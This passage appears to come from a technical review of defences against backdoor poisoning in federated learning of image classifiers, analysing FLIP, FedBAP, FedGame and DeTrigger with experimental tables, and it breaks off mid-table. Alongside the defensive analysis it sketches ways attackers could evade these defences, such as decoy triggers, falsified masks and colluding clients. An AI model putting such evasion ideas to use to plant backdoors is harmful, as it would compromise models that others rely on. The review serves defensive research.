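| No defence | 100.0 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 77.8 |
| Krum | 0.1 / 97.6 | 20.0 / 73.2 | 18.8 / 40.3 |
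| FLIP | 1.9 / 96.6 | 17.7 / 73.0 | 22.9 / 71.3 |
| FLIP without refusals | 22.4 / 97.2 | 30.7 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 75.3 |
| FLIP without hardening | 51.8 / 96.9 | 98.5 / 79.7 | 83.1 / 72.9 |

Krum beat FLIP on digits and roughly matched it on clothing, although *FLIP* states that all existing defences fail in this setting. Krum's accuracy was too low to be useful only on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show that FLIP needs both hardening and refusals. With hardening alone, more than half of the CIFAR-10 attacks still succeed, because hardening makes the model less confident in the attacker's label but doesn't always change its answer. The refusals then remove many of these answers, along with some correct ones. On digits, raising the threshold from 30% to 70% cut attack success to 0.9% but reduced clean accuracy to 88.9%.

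Another experiment, using the one-round attack on CIFAR-10, replaced the reconstructed triggers with either random shapes or the attacker's actual trigger. Training against random shapes had no effect, with attack success at about 81%. Training against the actual trigger reduced attack success to 2.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 7.8% and 4.1 points for the reconstructed triggers. So most of FLIP's loss of clean accuracy here comes from not knowing the trigger.

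The experiments also included attackers who knew about FLIP and added reconstructed triggers to their own poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 their attack succeeded only 14.0% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 60.1%, 11 points lower than under the ordinary attack. *FLIP* counts this as a failed attack, although the loss of accuracy might still serve an attacker who wanted to make the model useless.

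### FedBAP: one shared mask

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two designs. Clients send masks to the server, as in FederatedReverse, but only so that all clients can train against the same region of the image. The server does not flag labels or clients as suspicious.

The search happens once, at round 100 of 200. Every client searches the global model for a trigger for each label and keeps the smallest mask that works on at least 90% of its images. The server averages these masks and sets each pixel to 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The search takes 100 passes over the data per label, so a client makes 1,000 passes for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, compared with two in an ordinary round. It also requires all 100 clients to be available at the same time.

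Each client then chooses its own colours for the shared mask. It looks for the colours that most change the activations in the model's second-to-last layer, without trying to reproduce the attacker's. It stamps them on its images and trains on these with the correct labels, multiplying the loss by a scaling factor. Since the loss shrinks as the model adapts, the clients report their losses to the server, which averages them and adjusts the factor to keep the training effective.

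Yan and colleagues tested the system with 10% malicious clients and mildly non-IID data. They used the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, as well as LP, which plants the backdoor only in the layers that matter most to it, and A3FL, which adapts its trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 20 rounds.

| Attack | No defence | FLIP | FedBAP |
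|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| LP | 91.3% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| A3FL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.4% |

FLIP's complete failure against A3FL is serious because this attack accounts for the kind of training that FLIP relies on. FLIP was also somewhat less stable than its averages suggest. Under the patch attack, its worst round reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for FedBAP.

FedBAP's clean accuracy under the patch attack was 90.0%, four points higher than with no defence. Yan and colleagues attribute this to more robust features, but a simpler explanation is that their clients train for ten extra passes per round. A version without the adjustable scaling factor still had a clean accuracy of 89.5%, even though it failed to stop the backdoor, with attack success at 97.3%.

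Random colours inside the shared mask worked almost as well as the optimised ones, with attack success at 2.3%. This result and the failure of random shapes in FLIP's experiments suggest that recovering the trigger's location matters more than recovering its colours. Attackers would therefore have an obvious reason to falsify the mask, but FederatedReverse's experiments did not include clients that did so.

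If the masks contain only zeros and ones, a pixel survives among 100 honest clients if 50 of them include it. If ten of the 100 are attackers who send empty masks, 50 of the 90 honest clients, or 56%, must include the pixel. With 40 attackers, the requirement rises to 50 of 60, or 83%, which is hard to reach when clients search on non-IID data. FedBAP kept attack success below 6% in tests with 40% malicious clients, but those clients did not lie about their masks, and the scaling factor had to grow faster for the stronger attacks. Attackers could also wait until after round 100, when the mask is already fixed.

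The reported losses are another weak point. The server takes their plain average, so one extreme value can distort the scaling factor. In the experiments, the backdoor returned when the factor grew too slowly, and clean accuracy fell when the factor grew too fast.

*基于对比训练的联邦学习后门防御方法* (张, 朱 and colleagues, 2024) presents ContraFL, in which the server builds a pool of trigger generators from the global model. The server sends this pool to the clients, who add the generated triggers to their own training images, so the defense doesn't rely on masks reported by clients.

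## FedGame: one reconstructed trigger used to score every client

A server that holds some clean images can search for triggers itself, without reports from clients. In FedGame (Jia et al., NeurIPS 2023), the server searches only one model per round, the plain average of the client models. It then weights each client in the new global model based on how that client's model reacts to the recovered trigger.

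### The algorithm

The server starts with the global model Gₜ, the updates uᵢ from C clients and its own clean images. Jia and colleagues give these steps:

1. The server averages the updates with equal weights and adds the result to the global model, Aₜ = Gₜ + (1 / C) Σᵢ uᵢ. It uses this auxiliary model only for the search.
2. It runs a trigger reconstruction on Aₜ, which returns one candidate trigger and one target label y*.
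3. It rebuilds each client model, Lᵢ = Gₜ + uᵢ.
4. It stamps the candidate trigger onto its clean images, runs Lᵢ on them and calculates the client's genuine score, sᵢ = 1 − (share of stamped images that Lᵢ assigns to y*).
5. It updates the global model with a weighted average, Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + η (Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ) / (Σᵢ sᵢ).

Step 2 works with any reconstruction method. Jia and colleagues mostly used Neural Cleanse, which returns a candidate for every label, so the server has to pick one. They do not specify how, but the label with the highest anomaly index is the natural choice.

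Even an honest client scores about 0.9 at best if the server's images are spread evenly over ten labels. A tenth of the images already belong to y*, and an accurate model will assign those to y* with or without the trigger. This does no harm, because step 5 divides by the sum of the scores, so only the ratios between clients matter.

FedGame also scores clients with whatever trigger the search returns, without deciding whether there is a backdoor. In a round without attackers, this trigger is a natural shortcut of the averaged model, and the scores measure how strongly each honest client's model shares it.

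### One round with ten clients

Suppose ten clients take part, six of them malicious, and the server has 1,000 clean images. When the server searches the average of the clients' models for a trigger, it finds one close to the attackers' own.

| Client | Stamped images assigned to y* | Genuine score | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six malicious clients | 970 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
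| Honest client 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 24.3% |
| Honest client 2 | 120 | 0.88 | 23.8% |
| Honest client 3 | 150 | 0.85 | 23.0% |
| Honest client 4 | 110 | 0.89 | 24.1% |

The scores add up to 3.70, and the six malicious clients contribute 0.18 of that, so their combined weight is 4.9%, down from 60% under plain averaging.

The attackers may also scale their updates. In the main experiments, each malicious client multiplied its update by the total number of clients divided by the number of malicious ones, here 10 / 6 or about 1.67. If all six aim for the same backdoored model X, their updates alone move the global model all the way from Gₜ to X under plain averaging, but only 0.049 × 1.67, or about 8%, of the way with FedGame's weights.

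FedGame does not limit the size of an update, so attackers could in principle compensate for a low score by using a larger factor. In this example they would need a factor of about 21 instead of 1.67. This might not work, since a network that far from Gₜ may behave erratically, and no factor can compensate for a score of exactly zero. Jia and colleagues report that malicious clients' scores were almost always zero after the first few rounds.

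Dividing by the sum of the scores also helps if Gₜ already contains the backdoor and the honest clients inherit it. Suppose the honest clients each score 0.10 and the malicious clients each score 0.02, because honest training has removed more of the backdoor. The four honest clients still get 77% of the weight. The weights are undefined only if every client scores zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

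### The game and what the attacker may change

The name comes from a formal model of the contest between server and attacker. Let rᵢ be the number of poisoned images that malicious client i adds to its training data, as a share of the images it already has. In each round, the two sides compete over

Σ sᵢ (malicious) − Σ sⱼ (honest) + c Σ rᵢ (malicious)

The server chooses a candidate trigger and target label to minimize this objective, which means giving malicious clients low scores and honest clients high ones. The attacker chooses the poisoning shares and its own trigger to maximize it. The constant c determines how much the attacker values heavy poisoning compared with a good score.

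Neither side can solve the game exactly. The server does not know which clients are malicious, so it cannot calculate the objective and searches the averaged model for a trigger instead. It would run the same search against an attacker who never adapted. The game defines what a good candidate trigger should achieve, but the algorithm is not derived from it.

The attacker does not know which trigger the server will recover, so each malicious client uses the attacker's own trigger as a stand-in. The client sets aside 10% of its data, trains a trial model for each poisoning share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and estimates each model's score on the held-out images. It then submits a model trained with the share that gives the highest value of sᵢ + crᵢ.

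This attacker is less strategic than it sounds, because its rule favours either no poisoning or the maximum whenever a little poisoning is enough to make the trigger work. Suppose the client would score 0.90 without poisoning, 0.05 with a poisoned share of 0.1, and 0.01 with a share of 1. At c = 1, the default, the three options are worth 0.90, 0.15 and 1.01, so the client poisons as heavily as it can and makes itself easy to detect. At c = 0.6 they are worth 0.90, 0.11 and 0.61, so it does not attack.

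A malicious client would be most dangerous with a score sᵢ of 0.5, if its influence on the next global model is roughly sᵢ times the strength of its backdoor and that strength is 1 − sᵢ. The objective does not include this product of score and strength. Jia and colleagues varied c from 0.6 to 1 and found that it made little difference to attack success. They similarly explain that a large c gives malicious clients low scores, while a small c gives them weak backdoors.

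The attacker can also keep its trigger's position and outline fixed and adjust the colours by gradient descent, so that the current global model is more likely to predict the target label. This raised attack success to 12.43%. In another variant, malicious clients replaced part of their clean data with poisoned images instead of adding to it, and attack success was 9.71% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 10.69% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who did not optimise the poisoning share achieved 9.75%. Optimising it gained the attacker so little that these experiments are no evidence that the game contributes to FedGame's success.

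All malicious clients in the game share one trigger and one target label, and the server recovers only one trigger per round. In the example above, three of the six malicious clients could instead plant a conspicuous decoy while the other three plant a different trigger for another label. If the search finds the decoy, the second group would score about the same as honest clients. At 0.88 each, those three would together have 42% of the total weight. Lian and colleagues list two published attacks, DMBA and MT-FBA, that assign different triggers and targets to different malicious clients. Jia and colleagues did not test FedGame against either.

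Another weakness is that the server searches for the trigger in one model and uses it to score others. Some coordinated attacks keep the sum of the malicious updates fixed while changing the individual ones. For instance, two clients could add opposite disturbances to the same backdoored update, so that neither client's own model responds to the trigger but the average of their models does. The server would find the trigger in Aₜ and then give both clients high scores. According to Lian and colleagues, checks of model behaviour are largely untested against this kind of collusion. The attack would be difficult, since the disturbed models would still have to look normal on the server's stamped images, but it targets the step that keeps FedGame's computation low.

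### The main experiments

Jia and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. All ten clients took part in every round, and six were malicious. The MNIST model was a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each client made two passes over its data per round. The server held back a tenth of each training set as its clean data, which was 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

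The attacks included scaled updates in the style of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and the split trigger of Xie and colleagues. The table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, both in percent. FLTrust was the strongest of the other defences in most of these tests. It computes an update from the server's own clean data and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

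| Attack and client data | No attack, plain averaging | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FedGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, IID | 8.39 / 81.08 | 99.80 / 80.51 | 99.46 / 75.71 | 8.92 / 74.81 |
| Scaled, non-IID | 9.67 / 80.25 | 99.92 / 75.35 | 99.82 / 75.08 | 11.76 / 73.88 |
| Split trigger, IID | 8.39 / 81.08 | 93.44 / 80.90 | 66.58 / 75.17 | 8.81 / 73.18 |
| Split trigger, non-IID | 9.67 / 80.25 | 95.03 / 80.15 | 74.35 / 74.57 | 10.62 / 73.52 |

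An attack success rate of 8.92% here means the backdoor has practically disappeared. Models trained without any attack score 8.39%, probably because the test includes images that really have the target label. FedGame stays within about half a percentage point of that rate on IID data and about two points on non-IID data.

FedGame lowers clean accuracy. Against scaled updates on IID data, it reached 74.81%, compared with 80.51% for plain averaging. Much of this drop may come from excluding the six malicious clients. They train on their clean images as well as the poisoned ones, so plain averaging benefits from all the data, while a server that excludes them learns from only four clients. A run with just the four honest clients would have separated this effect from any unfair down-weighting among them, but Jia and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report how FedGame performs without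 an attack, which would be the usual situation for most servers.

On MNIST with IID data, FedGame reduced the scaled attack's success rate from 99.99% to 9.72%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.77% to 98.53%. Against Neurotoxin on the same data, attack success was 9.93% with FedGame, 13.02% with FLTrust and 99.97% with plain averaging.

Most of the other defences in the comparison had little chance of succeeding with six malicious clients out of ten. Krum and the median, which takes the middle value of each weight, look for agreement among the clients, so a malicious majority can mislead them. Jia and colleagues note that DeepSight, which sorts client models into clusters, cannot work once more than half the clients are malicious. Even so, Krum did about as well as FedGame against the split trigger on MNIST. With IID data, it had an attack success rate of 10.06% and a clean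 accuracy of 98.87%, compared with 9.56% and 97.84% for FedGame.

The comparison with FLTrust is more informative because FLTrust also uses clean data held by the server and does not need most clients to be honest. FLTrust compares the direction of updates, and a malicious client that also trains on plenty of clean images can produce an update in much the same direction as an honest client's. FedGame instead tests how the model responds to a trigger. On MNIST, FedGame's average genuine score for malicious clients soon dropped to zero, while its average for honest clients rose and then levelled off. FLTrust's scores for malicious clients fell more slowly, and its scores for honest clients also fell.

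The results for split triggers cover only the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues audited fifteen papers that used the split-trigger attack, including FedGame, and found that none checked whether individual pieces still worked after the defence. FedGame's low attack success suggests that the trigger recovered from the average identified most of the malicious clients, even though each had trained on only one piece. However, one client's piece could still have worked after the defence.

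### Changing the server's data, the attackers and the search

The server's clean images can come from a different domain than the clients' images. Jia and colleagues gave the server 5,000 photographs of road signs to protect the CIFAR-10 model, whose labels are animals and vehicles, and 6,000 pictures of clothing to protect the digit model. The results barely changed. Attack success on CIFAR-10 under the scaled attack was 9.24% with IID data and 12.03% with non-IID data, compared with 8.92% and 11.76% when the server had CIFAR-10 images.

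This works because a patch trigger is supposed to override whatever else is in the picture. A CIFAR-10 model has no correct class for a stop sign, but a backdoored one should still classify the sign as "bird" if it carries the trigger for birds. However, a clean model might classify most road signs as trucks, and if y* were "truck", every honest client would get a low score. The ratios between clients' scores would then depend on how each model classifies road signs. The server could correct for this by subtracting the share of unstamped images that the model assigns to y*, but FedGame's formula doesn't include this step.

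The server also needs few images. By default it had about a tenth as many as all the clients together. Attack success was 9.71% when it had 1% as many (roughly 500 images), 12.38% with 2%, and 9.75% with 5%. More data is unlikely to have made the defence worse, so the higher figure at 2% is probably due to chance, and differences of two or three points between single runs of FedGame are weak evidence. Jia and colleagues do not say which of the two datasets this test used.

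When eight of the ten clients were malicious, attack success on MNIST under FedGame was 9.84% if the server held images of digits and 10.12% if it held images of clothing. Under FLTrust it was 99.95%. FedGame works with a malicious majority because it does not score clients by how much they agree with each other. Having more attackers also strengthens the backdoor in the averaged model, which makes the trigger easier to reconstruct.

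Jia and colleagues increased the number of clients from 10 to 100, keeping the malicious share at 60%. Attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed between 8.92% and 10.82%, with no clear trend. The defence also worked when the server selected only some of the clients in each round, and with square triggers of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 pixels.

Two experiments changed the trigger search. The first replaced Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in the model's internal features as well as in the pixels, and attack success was 10.36%. The second stopped Neural Cleanse after 20 steps instead of 100 to produce a poor trigger. Malicious clients still received low scores, and attack success rose only to 13.23%.

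Jia and colleagues conclude that the trigger can be of low quality as long as it separates malicious clients from honest ones. This is true almost by definition, since the server uses the trigger only for that. It is hard to tell how poor the trigger was in this experiment, because they report the number of steps but not the size of the mask, its overlap with the real trigger, or how often it moved images to the target label. Judging by the early-stopping shortcut of Wang and colleagues, 20 steps may well have been enough to find the right label and a working, if untidy, patch. With six attackers out of ten, the backdoor in the averaged model was also about as strong as it could be. A harder test would combine a short search with a weak backdoor, or give the server a trigger for the wrong label.

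Scoring took an average of 0.148 seconds per client, or about 1.5 seconds per round for ten clients, on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. Jia and colleagues suggest that a large technology company could score millions of clients. A million would take 41 hours on one such card, but the server can run the tests in parallel because they are independent. It is unclear whether the 0.148 seconds include a share of the time spent on the search on the averaged model, which does not grow with the number of clients.

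### What the theorem covers

Jia and colleagues also prove that the global model under attack stays close to the one FedGame would have trained without an attack. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, so its gradients at two models a distance d apart differ by at least μd. It also assumes that these gradients differ by at most Ld, for a constant L, and that no gradient is longer than M.

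Let vᵢ be the weight of client i in the average without an attack, and wᵢ its weight with one. Let R be the sum of the poisoning shares rᵢ over all malicious clients, and let D = M Σ wᵢrᵢ. The theorem requires that, for every client in every round,

(1 − R)vᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ (1 + R)vᵢ

The proof then compares the two models round by round. If they are a distance d apart before a round, they are at most Ad + B apart after it, where

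A = √(1 − ημ + 2ηD + η²L² + 2η²LD)

B = √(2ηD(1 + ηL + 2ηD)) + 2ηRM

Here R and D are the largest values that occur in any round. If μ > 2D and the step size η is small enough, A is less than 1. Each round then shrinks the old differences and adds at most B, so in the long run the distance is at most B / (1 − A). For example, if A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the models end up at most 1 apart.

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it does not apply to the models in the experiments. It also assumes that malicious clients submit an ordinary gradient step on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, which excludes scaled updates. A small distance between two models' weights does not guarantee that the models respond to a trigger in the same way.

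The bound is weak even for a convex model. The assumptions alone limit the distance d between any two models to 2M / μ, because their gradients differ by at least μd and at most 2M. The theorem's bound is at least 2RM / μ, because B is at least 2ηRM and 1 − A is at most ημ. Once R reaches 1, the theorem therefore adds nothing to its assumptions. With six malicious clients, this happens as soon as each adds poisoned copies of a sixth of its images.

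If R is below 1, the condition on the weights limits where the theorem is useful. With six clients at a poisoning share of 0.1 each, R is 0.6, and every malicious client must keep at least 40% of the weight it would have had without an attack. In the experiments, FedGame works by reducing that weight to almost nothing, so the theorem can be useful only where the defence has left the attackers a substantial part of their influence.

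The bound has no term for the quality of the reconstructed trigger. That quality affects the result only through the clients' scores, which the theorem assumes stay close to what they would be without an attack. The proof does not show that the search will find the attackers' trigger, or that an honest client will score well on whatever trigger it finds.

### When only a few clients are malicious

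FedGame depends on the backdoor being visible in the plain average. It is visible when six of ten clients are malicious, but a more realistic attacker controls far fewer. If one client in ten is malicious and does not scale its update, the average contains only a tenth of that client's change. The real trigger may then move only some images to the target label, and a search that has to move nearly all of them needs a larger mask. Another label may then have the smallest mask, in which case the server will test its clients with a trigger unrelated to the attack.

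In that case the malicious client gets about the same score as everyone else, and FedGame behaves like plain averaging. The harm is limited, because with equal scores and η = 1, the new global model is exactly the auxiliary model Aₜ that the server has just searched. The attacker can therefore insert only a backdoor too weak for the search to find. If the attacker strengthens it in later rounds, the averaged model should eventually respond to the trigger clearly enough for the search to succeed, and the attacker's score will drop. Attack success would then settle near the level at which Neural Cleanse starts to detect a backdoor. Nobody seems to have measured that level for FedGame.

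The argument fails if the wrong trigger gives honest clients low scores. Suppose the search returns a natural shortcut to "bird", and nine honest clients with many bird pictures average 0.5, while a malicious client with a different target label scores 0.9. The malicious client's weight rises from 10% to 16.7%, and the new global model contains a stronger backdoor than the model the server searched.

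An attacker who scales its update avoids the dilution but also makes the backdoor easy to find. In experiments by Lian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, scaled attacks reached a success rate of 90 to 98% right after the last malicious update, whether they came from one client or four. Without scaling, the number of malicious clients mattered much more, and raising it from 1 to 14 out of 100 increased attack success by 48.7 percentage points. A single unscaled attacker would therefore test FedGame's search much better than the main experiments, in which 60% of clients were malicious.

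FedGame also worked when 20% of clients (two in ten) were malicious, the lowest share that Jia and colleagues tried. But under their scaling rule, each of the two multiplies its update by five, so the average still contains the backdoor at full strength.

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues comes closer to the difficult case. Attackers control 10 of the 100 clients, do not scale their updates in the main tests, and keep attacking for 300 rounds. The server selects ten clients per round, so on average one is malicious, and about a third of the rounds have no malicious client. In those rounds, FedGame would still search for a trigger and reweight the honest clients by whatever it found. But the benchmark gives the server no clean data, so FedGame cannot run in it unless its rules are changed.

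A lone attacker can do harm. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, studied decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours. With one attacker among 16 participants and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time on average in the honest participants' models, and more than 80% in those of the attacker's direct neighbours. Each neighbour averages only a few models, so the attacker has more influence there than it would with a server that averages all 16.

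The ARGUS defence includes a step that would help FedGame's server recognise a meaningless trigger. Several participants reconstruct a trigger from the same model, each using their own data, and compare the results. The triggers tend to cluster around the planted patch if the model is backdoored, but look like unrelated scattered pixels if it is clean. FedGame reconstructs one trigger per round from one set of images, so the server has nothing to compare within a round. It could compare triggers across rounds instead, since persistent attackers should produce the same patch each time. If the patch kept changing, the server could weight all clients equally.

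### Tests by other researchers

There is little independent evidence on FedGame. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, tested it in decentralised learning against three kinds of backdoor attack. FedGame lowered the attack success rate by only 2 to 12 percentage points, leaving it above 58% in every case. These results are much weaker than those of Jia and colleagues, but the setting is also very different. Without a server, each participant has to run the defence on the few models it receives from its neighbours. The average it searches for a trigger may contain no malicious model in that round, even if the participant's own model already has the backdoor from earlier rounds.

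The overview of defences in Lian and colleagues' November 2026 review lists no other outside test of FedGame. Biswas and colleagues describe FedGame but leave it out of their experiments because it relies on a server that sees every update. No one has yet published a repeat of the original experiments with a server, a small minority of attackers and unscaled updates.

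## DeTrigger: a candidate trigger for every client and label

DeTrigger, designed by Lee and colleagues, searches every client model for a trigger for every label. FedGame searches only the average of the client models, where a lone attacker's backdoor may be too weak to find. A server using Neural Cleanse could also search every client model for every label, but each search would take far longer, because Neural Cleanse adjusts a mask and a pattern in many small steps. DeTrigger calculates the direction of the first step and derives the trigger from it, with a few corrections.

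The server has to run each client's model, so DeTrigger does not work with secure aggregation. DeTrigger also needs between 10 and 1,000 clean images that cover all the labels. When the server finds a backdoored model, it removes the weights that the backdoor uses and averages the rest of the model with the other clients' models.

### Reading a trigger from gradients

The input gradient for a given image and label has one number for each pixel and colour channel. The number is positive if slightly raising the pixel's value in that channel would make the model more likely to predict the label, and negative if it would make the model less likely to predict it.

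Attackers use such gradients to make adversarial examples, which are ordinary images with small changes that cause a classifier to fail. Such changes exist for practically any model, but they usually have to be computed separately for each image. A trigger works on many images, but only in a model that learned to respond to it. Lee and colleagues therefore expect a backdoored model's gradients to combine a part that varies from image to image with a part that stays the same and traces the trigger. Averaging the gradients over several images should weaken the varying part and leave the constant one.

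DeTrigger first tested this on handwritten digits with ten clients. Five trained honestly, and five stamped a trigger of four white bars in the top-left corner of half their images. When the server averaged each model's gradients over ten clean images, the bars appeared for all five backdoored models and for none of the honest ones. Digits are an easy case, though, because the corners of the images are almost always black, so an honestly trained model is unlikely to respond to them.

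The server starts with one client model and one possible target label t. It runs each clean image through the model and then does one backward pass, which normally computes gradients for the weights but here continues to the image's pixels. The server keeps only the positive gradients, where raising a pixel's value pushes the prediction towards t, and averages them over the images.

It then rescales the averages so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and includes in the mask every position with a rescaled value above 0.5. For example, if five pixels have averages of 0.02, 0.01, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.03, these become 0.125, 0, 1, 0.875 and 0.25, and the mask contains the third and fourth pixels.

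An adversarial change is added to an image, while a trigger replaces part of it. In the last step, the server therefore overwrites the masked pixels of its clean images with the rescaled gradients, then recalculates the gradients. It repeats this to reduce the remaining traces of the individual images.

The server ends up with K × C candidate triggers, as many as Neural Cleanse would give it. Neural Cleanse shrinks its mask only as long as the trigger still moves nearly all the images to t, but DeTrigger doesn't guarantee that a candidate moves any images to t. Its rescaling also always sets the largest value to 1, so even a clean model yields a mask with at least one pixel.

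The server also loses information by discarding the gradient's negative numbers. A black square works mainly by lowering pixel values, so most of its effect would appear in those numbers.

### The softmax temperature

A classifier computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. DeTrigger divides the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before the conversion:

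p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / τ)

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values make the probabilities more even. DeTrigger uses τ = 5. The formula for the gradient shows why this could help. The direction that makes label t more likely is

∂ log p_t / ∂x = (1 / τ) Σ_k p_k (∂z_t / ∂x − ∂z_k / ∂x)

Each term compares a pixel's effect on the score of t with its effect on the score of another label k, weighted by the probability of k. Suppose a model has ten labels, and an image's true label has a score of 10 while the other nine have scores of 0. At τ = 1 the true label has a probability of 99.96%, so almost the whole gradient reflects how to turn this particular object into t, in large part by erasing it. At τ = 5 the comparison with the true label has a weight of only 45%, and the comparisons with the eight remaining labels together have 49%. Pixels that favour t over every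 other label, as a trigger's pixels do, then stand out more. The factor 1 / τ makes no difference, because the server rescales the result.

Lee and colleagues explain the effect geometrically, picturing the inputs that activate the backdoor as a cone whose tip lies near the point where the boundaries between the normal labels meet. Raising the temperature has a similar effect to moving an image closer to those boundaries, where more of the gradient should point into the cone. They present the cone as a hypothesis, but in their measurements, moderate temperatures above 1 did bring the recovered trigger closer to the real one.

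### Which candidates count as backdoors

The server first looks for compact candidates. It calculates the total variation of each one, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

TV(g) = Σ (|gᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − gᵢ,ⱼ| + |gᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − gᵢ,ⱼ|)

Here g is the map of processed gradients, and i and j are the row and column. A solid block scores lower than the same number of isolated pixels, as with TABOR's penalty on scattered pixels. If the map contains only zeros and ones, a 4 × 4 square of ones away from the edges has a total variation of 16. The server marks a client model as suspicious if any of its candidates has a total variation below a threshold, and it records that candidate's label as a possible target.

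Unlike the anomaly index, this test does not compare a model's labels with each other, so it works for a model with two labels or one in which most labels have a backdoor. But the server needs a threshold for what counts as low. Lee and colleagues adapt this threshold to the size of the images and have the server set it from gradients it calculates itself.

The DeTrigger paper plots the lowest total variation for each client, and backdoored models mostly have lower values than honest ones. But some honest models fall below the threshold and some backdoored ones stay above it, so the test makes mistakes in both directions, which the paper attributes to the non-IID data. A low total variation also doesn't show that a mask works as a trigger. A single-pixel mask has a total variation of at most 4, less than the square's, but one pixel would rarely change a prediction.

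A second test therefore checks whether the candidates work. The server stamps each suspicious candidate onto its clean images and runs the model it came from on them. If the predictions do not move to the target label, the server clears the client, which corrects a false positive from the first test. If they do, the server treats the trigger as confirmed and tries it on all the models that were not suspicious. It also flags any model whose predictions move to the target label, which corrects false negatives.

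Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 share a trigger, and the first test marks clients 1, 2 and 7. The candidate triggers from clients 1 and 2 move the clean images to the target label, but the one from client 7 does not, so the server clears client 7. It then tries the two confirmed triggers on the other models and finds that they also work on client 3's model.

This works only if the first test finds at least one of the attackers who share a trigger. In the main experiments, 25 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects ten clients per round. In about 18% of rounds, exactly one of the ten is malicious, and if the first test misses it, there is no other attacker in that round whose trigger could expose it. The server could reduce this problem by keeping confirmed triggers from earlier rounds.

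The check for false positives also has a gap, because a candidate trigger can work on a model without a backdoor. For example, a small meaningless patch may pass the test if the client's data is mostly images of birds. If other honest clients' models share the same shortcut, the server will flag them too when it tries the patch on them. Lee and colleagues do not report how many honest clients the two tests flagged or how many malicious ones they missed. Their experiments measure the defense's effect on the model's accuracy and on the attack, including the effect of the repair.

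### The cost of a round

The timing experiment used a round with 50 clients, 25 of them malicious, and averaged 100 trials on a server with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. DeTrigger took about 0.71 seconds. Lee and colleagues give the other times as multiples of this, and the seconds in the table were calculated from those multiples.

| Method | Time relative to DeTrigger | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
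| Median | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| DeTrigger | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| FLTrust | 2.23 | 1.58 |
| TABOR | 182.57 | 130 |
| Neural Cleanse | 251.46 | 179 |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that discards the most distant client models and averages the rest. DeTrigger took as long as Multi-Krum and less than half as long as FLTrust, neither of which looks for triggers.

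Over 200 rounds, DeTrigger would add less than two and a half minutes to training, while Neural Cleanse would add almost ten hours. Lee and colleagues consider that delay a serious obstacle, but three minutes per round may be acceptable in applications where clients need longer than that to train and upload their models. In a further test on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 100 clients, all three trigger searches took longer as clients were added, but DeTrigger remained far faster than the other two.

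DeTrigger is faster because it makes fewer passes through the model. If Neural Cleanse takes S steps for each search and DeTrigger calculates the gradients R times on the same number of images, Neural Cleanse needs about S / R times as many passes. With 1,000 steps and four gradient calculations, the ratio would be 250. The measured speedup therefore depends heavily on when the slower methods stop. TABOR may have finished before Neural Cleanse because it stopped after fewer steps, although its four penalties require more work at each step.

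It would be fairer to compare DeTrigger with Neural Cleanse as FedGame uses it, on one averaged model per round. Neural Cleanse would then need about 3.6 seconds, one fiftieth of 179, and DeTrigger would search 50 client models in about a fifth of that time. FedGame would still have to score the clients after its search. The main reason to search the average was the time needed to search each client separately, and that reason largely disappears if DeTrigger's triggers are good enough.

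### How close the triggers are to the real ones

The main experiments used four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German road signs with 43 labels) have images of 32 × 32 pixels, and STL-10 has images of 96 × 96 pixels. Lee and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers on the first three, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The data was non-IID with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and malicious clients stamped the trigger on a quarter of their training images. The trigger was usually a red square, 4 × 4 pixels on the 32 × 32 images and 16 × 16 on STL-10.

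Trigger error is the sum of the absolute differences between the recovered trigger and the real one. With a single clean image on the server, the error was high and DeTrigger blocked only about 60% of the attack. With ten images, chosen at random from 1,000, both the error and the blocking rate improved markedly. With only one image, the server has nothing to average over, so the gradient still contains whatever is particular to that image. Ten images is far fewer than the 5,000 that FedGame's server held by default for CIFAR-10.

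The next table shows results for eight triggers on CIFAR-10 with the small network. The last two columns give the fall in attack success and in clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues call both accuracy drops in percent, which could mean percentage points or a percentage of the original value.

| Trigger | Trigger error | Fall in attack success (%) | Fall in clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 6.60 | 99.12 | 10.87 |
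| Green square | 9.81 | 99.36 | 7.75 |
| Blue square | 7.76 | 98.47 | 5.81 |
| Top left | 10.04 | 98.63 | 11.63 |
| Bottom right | 7.09 | 98.03 | 9.01 |
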